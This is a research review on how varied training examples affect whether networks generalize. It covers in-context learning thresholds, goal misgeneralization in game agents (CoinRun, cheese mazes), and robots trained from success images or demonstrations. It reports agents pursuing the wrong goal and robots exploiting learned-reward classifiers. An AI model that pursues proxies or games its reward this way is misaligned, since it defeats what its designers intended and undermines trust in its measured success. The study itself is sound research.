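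Here the size principle works against the person who chose the tasks, because the longer training goes on, the more the data favor the narrow hypothesis that no other tasks exist.

Setting the odds to even gives the number of steps at which memorizing takes over:

N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks increases the difference in complexity. It also reduces ΔL, because a large enough set of stored tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general formula. Suppose α is 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks doubles the difference in complexity and halves ΔL. The fraction in brackets would then be four times as large, and the network would generalize for 16 times as many steps. If ΔL became small enough, generalization could last longer than any practical training run.

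In grokking, by contrast, the network memorizes first and generalizes later. Both methods eventually get every training sum right, so memorizing has no lasting advantage in accuracy. But in the in-context experiments, a network that stores the tasks needs fewer examples in the prompt, so storing them continues to reduce its training error.

A wider network memorizes in cases where a narrower one would still generalize. Wurgaft and colleagues account for this with a smaller β, which lowers the penalty for complexity. But they fitted β to the networks' behavior, so this describes the effect of width more than it explains it. They also acknowledge that compressed file size is only a rough measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn.

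Their formula nevertheless explained 97% of the variation in predictions on the regression problem, and it did about as well on a problem in which the network estimates the mix of colored balls in an urn. It also led them to disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward memorizing, so the apparent threshold may partly reflect how long the researchers trained their networks.

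### A race and a limit

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* gives evidence of two separate thresholds. The networks learned to predict sequences from Markov chains, which move among ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain, with its own table of probabilities, counts as one task. To generalize, a network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and checks what came next. To memorize, it summarizes the sequence, identifies which chain produced it and retrieves that chain's probabilities.

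Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them and never learned the general method. The researchers attribute this to a race between memorizing and developing the general method. The general method took about the same time to develop however many chains there were, while memorizing took longer with more chains. When the researchers slowed the development of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorizing easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. With exactly 94 chains, some networks learned the general method and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

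Networks trained on between 94 and about 7,000 chains generalized first and memorized later. Above 7,000, the researchers expect a network of this size to keep generalizing, because it can't store and retrieve so many chains. They estimated this limit from how rapidly the generalizing period lengthened as they added chains. They also estimated it from the share of chains that networks memorized, and got about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorizing mechanism, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities cut the limit to a tenth.

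The number of tasks also has a simple effect on how much data memorizing takes. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive it for artificial documents. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is just a list of frequencies for the K words in the vocabulary. A network that has never seen a topic can do no better than count words. After t words, the best estimate of the probability that a given word comes next is

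(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + K)

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that appeared three times in the first ten would have a probability of 4/42, or about 10%. The amount of data needed to learn this formula depends on the vocabulary and the length of the documents but not on the number of topics. A network that instead stores the topics has to estimate about D × K frequencies, which it can do only if the training text contains more words than that. For 512 topics and 32 words, that is about 16,000 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Ten times as many topics would require ten times as much text.

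Small transformers closely matched both predictions, which used no fitted numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that with enough data, a network will always switch from the general formula to the stored topics unless something limits its size or training. The limit of about 7,000 chains would be one such limit.

They also object to calling the later stage "memorizing", because the network stores topics rather than documents and correctly predicts new documents on familiar topics. A robot that had learned 512 kitchens this way could clear a mess it had never seen from a table, provided the table was in one of those kitchens.

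### Which tasks to add

In all these in-context experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the two distributions differ, in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They used the regression problem, but let some coefficients vary widely from one training task to the next and others only a little. For a simplified transformer, they derived an exact formula for the error on any mixture of test tasks.

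Adding training tasks always reduced the error when the test tasks varied in the same way as the training tasks, but it could increase the error when the test tasks depended mainly on coefficients that had hardly varied in training. A possible explanation is that a larger set of tasks gives the network better evidence that those coefficients are usually small, so it relies less on signs in the prompt that they are large.

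Letey and colleagues use the formula to measure how poorly training and test tasks match. This measure also had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of an ordinary two-layer transformer. When there were few training tasks, concentrating them on the coefficients that mattered most in the test could work better than a perfect match, because the network then learned a few things well instead of many badly. This advantage shrank as the number of training tasks increased.

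*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) defines diversity as the number of separate directions in which tasks vary, not the number of tasks. More diversity of this kind improved generalization and shortened the long period early in training when a network makes little progress. The paper also offers an explanation for why networks sometimes seem to succeed outside their training distribution.

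### Why the thresholds are not targets

The thresholds differ by a factor of several hundred, even though all of these networks were small and their problems simple.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Threshold | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rewriting | Replacement rules | About 400 | Diversity of the strings |
| Regression, larger network | Lists of coefficients | 16,384–32,768 | Number of coefficients, weight decay |
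| Regression, smaller network | Lists of coefficients | 2,048–4,096 | Width and depth of the network |
| Markov chains, general method appears | Chains | About 94 | Speed of learning each method |
| Markov chains, memorizing becomes impossible | Chains | About 7,000 (estimated) | Capacity of the network |
| Remainders after division by 113 | Individual sums | Somewhat under 1,500 | Random starting weights |

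An engineer would have to decide what counts as one task before applying these numbers to a large language model. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or how to measure their diversity. The same question arises for conversations meant to teach an assistant good conduct, since a hundred conversations about refusing dangerous requests could count as a hundred tasks or as one.

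In the experiments, larger networks could memorize more tasks, which suggests that a large model would need more diversity to generalize. But a large model has also learned a great deal before it sees examples of a goal, and it may need few examples to apply a general rule it already knows. Experiments on networks trained from scratch can't show which effect is stronger.

A sharp threshold may not exist in a large model. Varma and colleagues explain that their transitions are abrupt because the network has only two kinds of solution. They expect realistic tasks to involve many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. A model might then generalize in some respects while still copying in others.

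These experiments differ from learning a goal mainly in what the learner could copy. In most of them, the alternative to the general method was a list of tasks, which grew with every new task. The robot could instead learn the single rule "wooden table in morning light", and adding photographs from the same shelf does not make that rule harder to learn. The networks that learned only highly repetitive string rules are closer to the robot's case. They could apply new rules of the same type, so they had not simply stored a list, but they failed on less repetitive rules until the training data included all three types.

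## Game-playing agents trained with the goal in one place or in many

An agent can receive the correct reward in every training game and still learn the wrong goal. Each rewarded ending is an example of what the designer wants. If all the endings share an irrelevant feature, an agent that pursues that feature gets as much reward as one that pursues the goal.

### A coin that never moves

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still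 got past the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

The variety among the training levels did help. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it can play new ones. All the agents played for the same total time, but on different numbers of levels. The success rates below are for the better of two network designs.

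| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

In a maze game, the agents needed even more variety. They solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000, and 99% after training on 128,000.

In the CoinRun test levels, however, the coin was also at the far right. An agent that had learned only to reach the end would have scored as well as one that had learned to get the coin, so the 98.3% measures skill but doesn't show which goal the agent learned. New arrangements of platforms and monsters teach an agent to get through a level, but to learn to pursue the coin rather than the end, it also needs levels where the coin is somewhere else.

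Varied training can even make a wrong goal more harmful, because it makes the agent more skilled. Langosco and colleagues list diverse training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that has only memorized a few sequences of moves fails in a new level without pursuing any goal.

"Run to the end" is a rough description of what the agent learned. Its network had two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate rose near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic still gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times. The two parts of the network had therefore learned different surface features from the same levels.

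### How often the pattern has to break

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures where some levels had a randomly placed coin. With only 2% of such levels, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and higher percentages helped further. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the experiments, a reader estimated the reduction at about two thirds. But the reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common.

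The results were less encouraging in a maze experiment where a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner will still end up close to cheese two squares away, even though that placement contradicts the rule "go to the corner".

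Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of training levels must distinguish the right goal from a wrong one for an agent to learn the right one. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. In two of their three games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the goal was cheese that usually lay on a dish and the agent could learn to seek the dish instead, about 1% was enough.

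These percentages can be high because an agent in training maximizes its average reward, which rare exceptions hardly affect. In the simplest account of learning, by contrast, a single counterexample eliminates a rule. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns one point, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the learner's inductive bias.

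The share of exceptions can matter even when their number is large. The researchers generated new mazes throughout training, so an agent trained on 1% distinguishing mazes kept encountering new ones, yet it still learned the wrong goal in two of the games.

The proposed remedy is to select levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. The corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. Repeatedly choosing high-regret levels therefore fills the training set with levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and nobody has to know in advance which feature is misleading. In theory, an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret cannot learn the wrong goal. The strongest version of the method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal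 from the wrong one. However, it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. A more realistic version estimated that score from the agent's own best attempts. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the estimates were so poor that one method of selecting levels did worse than ordinary training.

The method also needs a correct reward in the exceptional levels and a way to produce those levels. For example, if the family's camera is fixed to its shelf, there will be no evening photographs from another kitchen for a selection rule to pick.

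Sometimes the training data already contains the exceptions, but the agent loses little by ignoring them. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues built a game called Monster Gridworld, in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Shields give no points, but each destroys one attacking monster. A good player therefore collects shields until the monsters are gone, then collects apples.

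The researchers trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on games of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on the shortest games rarely played without them. In testing, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. Every agent had earned points for apples and none for shields, so even the short games contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. The additional steps helped because they included play without monsters, and another thousand games of 25 steps would have added hardly any of that.

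Shah and colleagues also found a failure that nobody had designed. An agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. They report a similar failure in a language model that asked needless questions about simple sums.

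### Color, shape and chance

When two goals fit the training equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a maze in which the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

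Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a preference for color over shape does not fully explain such agents' choices. The agent received a shrunken version of the picture, in which the lines vanished about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew the objects to remove this difference, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line.

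The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line mainly in one of these grids could easily overlook a line of the other color. Changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes, could change which grid an agent relied on. On a plain black background, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The rest is unexplained, and some agents may have learned to recognize the line by its shape.

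The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the random seed. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. An engineer who trained a single agent could not have known whether it was typical.

Small agents suit these experiments because researchers know the true reward, can change one thing at a time, and can repeat a 40-minute training run a thousand times. The experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even with a correct reward and plenty of practice. They are much weaker evidence about which wrong goal a larger system would learn, or how often. These networks started from random weights and were trained only on their game, so they began with no information that a coin matters more than a wall. A model trained on text about coins does have such information, though it may also have learned misleading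 associations.

### When a second goal adds to the first

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another. They used eight-by-eight mazes in which the goal was an object with one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which was always red or black, for another three million steps. This produced 96 two-stage agents, bringing the total to 108. For a mathematical model of the results, they trained another 190 agents, most of them in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

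The researchers tested what the agents had learned to pursue by placing them in mazes with two objects and no reward to learn from. They added the color green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that a larger difference between two scores means a more predictable choice. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during it.

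Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did, the opposite of what the line and gem seemed to show. The cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the color of the walls, the weakest. But the preference varied with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. The two studies used different networks, colors and shapes, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so a preference for shape or color seems to depend on the setup.

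Earlier goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross pursued blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent pursued that feature more strongly after the second stage, and pursued the new feature less than it would have without the first stage. An agent that already pursued red things could find red crosses without learning much about crosses.

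Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of following the network's 4.8 million weights, it simulates training on ten hidden numbers, w. The value of an object and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is alone in the maze are

V = φ · Sw

probability = exp(V) / (1 + exp(V))

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's features. The matrix S describes how strongly training on each feature affects its own value and those of other features. Training on a goal raises its value until it reaches 1/τ, where τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. If no distractor is present and training runs to completion, the hidden numbers change as follows:

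w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − V_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

Each stage moves w straight to the nearest point where the current goal has the required value. Because it makes no other change, it leaves much of the earlier learning in place.

In a simplified case, all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, all values start at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
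|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 1 when its training begins, so red and cross gain only half a point each. Red becomes stronger, the cross stays weak, and the diamond keeps its full value. Reversing the training order swaps the values of the cross and the diamond. In the last row, the agent values a blue cross and a red diamond as much as the two objects it was trained on, although neither was ever a goal.

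The real agents behaved similarly. Most pursued few of the 24 objects, but they pursued more after longer training with more distinct features. This is a serious problem for the idea that variety reveals what the examples have in common. Someone who rewards an agent for reaching a red diamond and then a red cross may want to teach it "red". A learner that eliminates contradicted rules would drop both shapes. These agents valued red most but still valued the shapes somewhat, so the second example partly added the cross as a goal when it should only have ruled out the diamond.

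Random coins had the opposite effect in CoinRun, probably because an agent that ran past them lost reward. In the two-stage mazes without distractors, an agent lost nothing by continuing to value diamonds while it learned to reach crosses. Varied examples isolate the intended feature only if training penalizes the pursuit of other features. In the mathematical model, a distractor provides this penalty because training lowers the value of its features. An unrewarded diamond in the same maze as the red cross would serve the same purpose as the photograph of the dirty table. Brown and Young did not train agents on both goals in the same stage, so their results don't show whether mixing the examples would also help.

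The model used 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. On training histories it had not been fitted to, its average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing at random and 0.207 for a version based only on the last goal. When fitted only to agents with one goal, it predicted agents with two goals much better than chance. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.155, so order explains only a small part of the differences among agents. The model also adds up the values of an object's features to get the object's value. This suits colored shapes, but a goal such as "a cleared table" may depend on how its parts are related.

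### Learning several goals and asking which one was meant

Engineers usually can't list every misleading feature and vary it, but they may have many unlabeled recordings of new situations. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use such data to find where the labeled examples are ambiguous. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must classify the labeled examples correctly. It also rewards the heads for making statistically independent predictions on the unlabeled data. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could give the opposite of another's answer while relying on the same feature.

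For the family's robot, one head might learn to detect dishes and another morning light. The two would agree on the original photographs but disagree on a picture of a cleared table in the evening. The program would then show the family that picture and keep the head that matched their answer. This is close to the ambiguity identification that Soares proposed, but it also uses the unlabeled pictures to direct the questions toward situations the robot will meet.

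Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on image and text classification. When a misleading feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis did better with four labels from the new situation than two further-training methods did with 128. It needs so few because it uses them only to choose between classifiers that are already trained.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. They trained it on levels with the coin at the end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person compared two pictures and chose the correct candidate, and the agent then trained on that candidate's scores. The researchers tested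 the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows that an agent that ignores coins will still touch more than half of them on its way, so a researcher can't count every coin as evidence of the right goal. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is better evidence that it was looking for one. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper has no comparison with an agent trained on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covers a single game with two obvious candidate goals.

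Both methods depend on what the unlabeled situations contain. If none of them shows a cleared table in the evening, training won't push the heads to separate dishes from light. The number of candidates also matters. With two heads and three confounded features, it may be that neither head has learned the right feature. A person's answer can only separate goals that would lead that person to answer differently. If the family can't see the dirty glass behind the fruit bowl in a picture, their answer about it won't show whether they want a cleared table or one that looks cleared to them.

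## Robots given success images or demonstrations

The game-playing agents learned wrong goals even though their reward was correct. A household robot usually has no such reward, because nothing in the kitchen measures whether the table is cleared. If engineers also use examples to train the reward, it can include surface features of those examples, and the robot then practices until it is good at producing them.

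### From photographs to a reward

The basic method begins with photographs of the cleared table and of other states, such as the table during dinner. A neural network learns to tell the two sets apart and gives every new camera image a probability of success, p. The robot then practices with log p as its reward. The reward is 0 when p is 1, −0.7 when p is 0.5 and −4.6 when p is 0.01, so the robot learns movements that lead to images with a high p.

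Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain that a practicing robot reaches states unlike any in the training pictures, and the classifier mistakenly gives some of them high scores. Because the robot is trained to get high scores, it tends to find these states and return to them. If every picture of an uncleared table shows plates in the middle, for example, the robot might learn to push the plates to the edge. Pictures of every failed state the robot can reach would prevent this, but there are too many ways of failing to clear a table to photograph them all.

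Engineers can also skip the classifier and have the robot match a single goal image. The robot then tries to match everything in view, including details the family doesn't care about. Suppose the image shows a cleared table in the morning and has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. If evening light darkens every pixel by 0.2, the squared differences add up to 400. If a dirty plate instead changes 300 pixels by 0.5, they add up to 75. By this measure, a table with a dirty plate in the morning is much closer to the goal than a cleared table in the evening.

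Singh and colleagues also tested a task in which a robot arm had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Their success images showed books in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. A single goal image would have created a further problem, because the robot would have had to aim for the pictured slot wherever it started.

### The robot's own attempts as negatives

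From 2018 on, several research groups looked for ways to make learned rewards harder to exploit. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that keeps retraining the classifier while the robot practices. The success examples stay the same, but the negatives are the states the robot has just visited. If the robot finds a state that wrongly gets a high score, that state soon becomes a negative and its score falls.

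The researchers tested VICE in simulation with 500 to 10,000 success examples per task. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three meters away. With an ordinary classifier trained with random movements as negatives, the robot ended 2.7 or 3.9 meters from the goal on average, depending on how the researchers defined the objective. With VICE, it ended about 0.6 meters away. VICE also did better than a correct reward given only inside the goal region, probably because the learned score also rose as the robot got closer.

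A weakness of VICE is that it counts everything the robot does as failure, including its successes. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, using a grid world where an agent moved colored blocks according to instructions. As the agent improved, more of the states labeled as failures were correct arrangements, which made the reward model less accurate and the agent worse again. The best remedy they found was to discard the 75% of the agent's states that the reward model scored highest and use only the rest as examples of failure.

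The agent then succeeded 99.5% of the time, but the best results took more than 100,000 examples, or roughly 100 for each of the 990 possible instructions. With 8,000 examples, or about 8 per instruction, it succeeded 60% of the time.

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples by letting the robot ask questions. At regular intervals, it showed a person the image its classifier had scored highest since the last question and asked whether it showed a success. They also tried the common method of asking about the images whose classification was least certain, but this worked poorly. A robot exploits failures that are wrongly classified as successes, and these are by definition among the high-scoring images.

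On a real robot arm, each method received 80 success images per task. The tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and shelve a book. VICE alone never managed the mug task, but with 25 questions added, it succeeded in all ten trials. A "no" answer changed nothing, because the method already counted the robot's states as negatives. The improvement therefore came from at most 25 additional success images. The robot had produced these itself, so they probably showed positions of the mug and arm that the original 80 lacked.

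### Five examples and many other tasks

A person can often understand a goal from a few pictures because of what they already know. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), Xie, Singh and colleagues tried to give a robot some of this knowledge by first training it on many other goals. For a task about arranging objects, they collected 5,490 images covering 122 goals, such as one object to the left of another. Each goal had about 25 positive and 45 negative examples.

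The method, a form of meta-learning, looks for starting weights θ from which a network can learn any of these goals quickly. For each training goal, it takes five positive examples and adjusts the weights:

θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on the five examples)

Here α is the step size. The method then tests the adjusted network on other positive and negative examples of the same goal and changes θ to reduce the errors. After many rounds, five positive examples of a new goal are enough to produce a usable classifier.

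The robot's arm was in a random position in every training picture, so the network could learn from the other goals that the arm doesn't matter. It could then disregard the arm even if all five pictures of a new goal happened to show it in the same place. That could lead to errors if the new goal were about the arm.

In a simulated 3D environment, an agent trained with this method reached the right object in 78% of 45 trials, compared with 33% for an agent that tried to match the closest of the five success images pixel by pixel. The trials used objects from training in new combinations. On a real robot with new objects, the most common failure involved unfamiliar distractor objects in the picture.

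The agent could still exploit the classifiers. When it had to arrange a simulated rope into a given shape, it often got a high score on tasks it failed. Learning from other goals had reduced the number of examples needed for a new one, but the agent still had an incentive to find the classifier's mistakes.

### Predicting success directly

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, removed the separate reward. Their network takes a state and a possible action and estimates how likely the robot is to reach a success later. Training gives the success examples a target of 1. For any other state, the target depends on the network's own estimate for the next state:

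target = γw / (1 + γw), where w = C / (1 − C)

C is the network's output for the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. If C is 1/3, then w is 0.5, and with γ = 0.99 the target is about 0.33. A state just before a likely success therefore gets a value almost as high as the next state's, and training gradually passes this value back to earlier states.

With 200 success examples per task, the method learned to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, which none of the earlier methods managed. It also learned to reach an object whose size changed every time, so the robot could not reproduce any of its success images. It was the only method to make progress at clearing an object off a table from camera images, though all the methods struggled with harder image-based tasks.

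Eysenbach and colleagues also point out an assumption that earlier methods had made without stating it. Success examples show how often a state appears among successes, but not how often it leads to success. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | state) = P(state | success) × P(success) / P(state)

where P(state) is how often the person who gave the examples was in that state. The learner doesn't know this, so it substitutes how often the robot has been there.

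Suppose the family puts things away on a high shelf 90% of the time and on a low shelf 10% of the time, and both are equally acceptable. The robot's arm is low, so the high shelf makes up 5% of its experience and the low shelf 20%. The robot would calculate 0.9/0.05 = 18 for the high shelf and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the low one. It would therefore rate the high shelf as 36 times as likely to count as success, even though the split in the photographs reflects only the family's height.

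Eysenbach and colleagues therefore analyze a cautious alternative, in which the robot assumes the least favorable frequencies. The robot then tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest, and does reasonably well even if some are mislabeled.

The following table compares these approaches. The tasks differed, so it doesn't rank them.

| Method | Examples of the goal | Additional data | Result |
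|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, real arm | 80 images | None during practice | 0% on mug, cloth and book |
| VICE, real arm | 80 images | Robot's own states | Mug 0%, cloth 100%, book 60% |
| VICE with questions, real arm | 80 images | Robot's own states, 25–75 answers | 100% on all three |
| Learning from other goals, simulated navigation | 5 images | Labeled images of other goals | 78% |
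| Predicting future success, simulated arms | 200 states | Robot's own states | Higher reward than earlier methods, no success rates given |

### When the reward recognizes the demonstrations

In adversarial imitation learning, the examples are recordings of someone doing the whole task. A classifier called the discriminator, much like the one in VICE, learns to tell images in the recordings from images of the robot's attempts. The robot gets a high reward when the discriminator classifies images of its attempts as coming from the recordings.

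In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm with 100 recordings of a person lifting a red block. An improved version of the standard method scored about 165 out of 200, but the score fell to about 30 when they added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The discriminator, the network that rewards the robot for behavior resembling the recordings, had memorized where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 recordings. It could therefore distinguish the recordings from the robot's attempts whatever the arm did, so the reward no longer depended much on whether the robot lifted the block.

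To confirm this, the researchers trained another robot with the blocks starting in the same positions as in the recordings. The discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify the recordings, and the robot learned much better. The discriminator also rejected 25 new recordings of people doing the task correctly, so it had memorized individual recordings instead of learning what they had in common.

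The 100 recordings showed the irrelevant blocks in many different places. This diversity didn't help, because the robot's attempts began with the blocks in other places, and a large network could memorize all the positions in the recordings. Varying an irrelevant feature among the positive examples is not enough if its values still distinguish them from the negatives. For the family's robot, photographs taken at every hour of the day would have the same flaw if each hour's light differed slightly from the light in which the robot practiced.

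Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses the first ten frames of each recording and each attempt. These frames show no progress on the task yet, so only irrelevant features can distinguish recordings from attempts. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames better than chance, training pushes it in the opposite direction. The researchers also ended each attempt early once it seemed to be succeeding, so that fewer successes would count as negatives. Together, the two changes raised the score with the extra blocks to about 180.

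The remedy worked only when the researchers also altered the images at random, for instance by cropping them or changing their brightness. Without these alterations, the score was about 10. The remedy also requires a period before the task begins, and it can't remove an irrelevant feature that appears only later.

Later papers tried other remedies. In *SeMAIL* (2023), an earlier method gave the learner almost no useful reward when its video background differed from the demonstrator's. Modeling the background separately from the task largely solved this. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) applies the idea of looking for features whose relation to the label stays the same, and reports consistent improvements.

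### More demonstrations or more places

A robot can also learn to copy a person's movements directly, without a reward. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments that varied the number of demonstrations separately from the places and objects in them. People recorded two tasks with hand-held grippers. In one, they poured from a bottle into a mug and set the bottle on a red coaster. In the other, they placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

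The researchers recorded 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They made 120 recordings per object or place, about 90% of which were usable, and trained robots on various subsets. Testers scored each robot from 0 to 1 without knowing which subset it had learned from.

The table shows how robots trained on about 450 demonstrations each scored in new places with new objects. The scores come from the study's raw results.

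| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations in each | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 112 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | About 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | About 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | About 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Doubling the demonstrations in eight places, to about 900, did not improve on these scores. In the mouse task, the score was 0.56, compared with 0.85 for half as many demonstrations spread over 32 places.

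New places were harder for the robots than new objects. After training with eight objects, they scored about 0.8 on unfamiliar objects, but after training in eight places, they scored only 0.69 and 0.60 in unfamiliar places. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made little difference with 16.

The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law. For the mouse task, the published scores give approximately

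1 − score = 1.26 × N^(−0.68)

where N is the number of places, each with its own object. Each doubling of N thus removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall. By this rule, a score of 0.99 would take about 1,200 places, but that is a long extrapolation from six data points, the largest of which is 32. The formula is also only approximate within that range, since it gives an impossible shortfall of 1.26 for a single place.

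Performance leveled off as the number of demonstrations grew, instead of following such a law. It did so at about 400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, which is 50 per place in each case. In a separate experiment with 16 places and 64 objects, increasing the total number of demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 slightly lowered the scores on both tasks.

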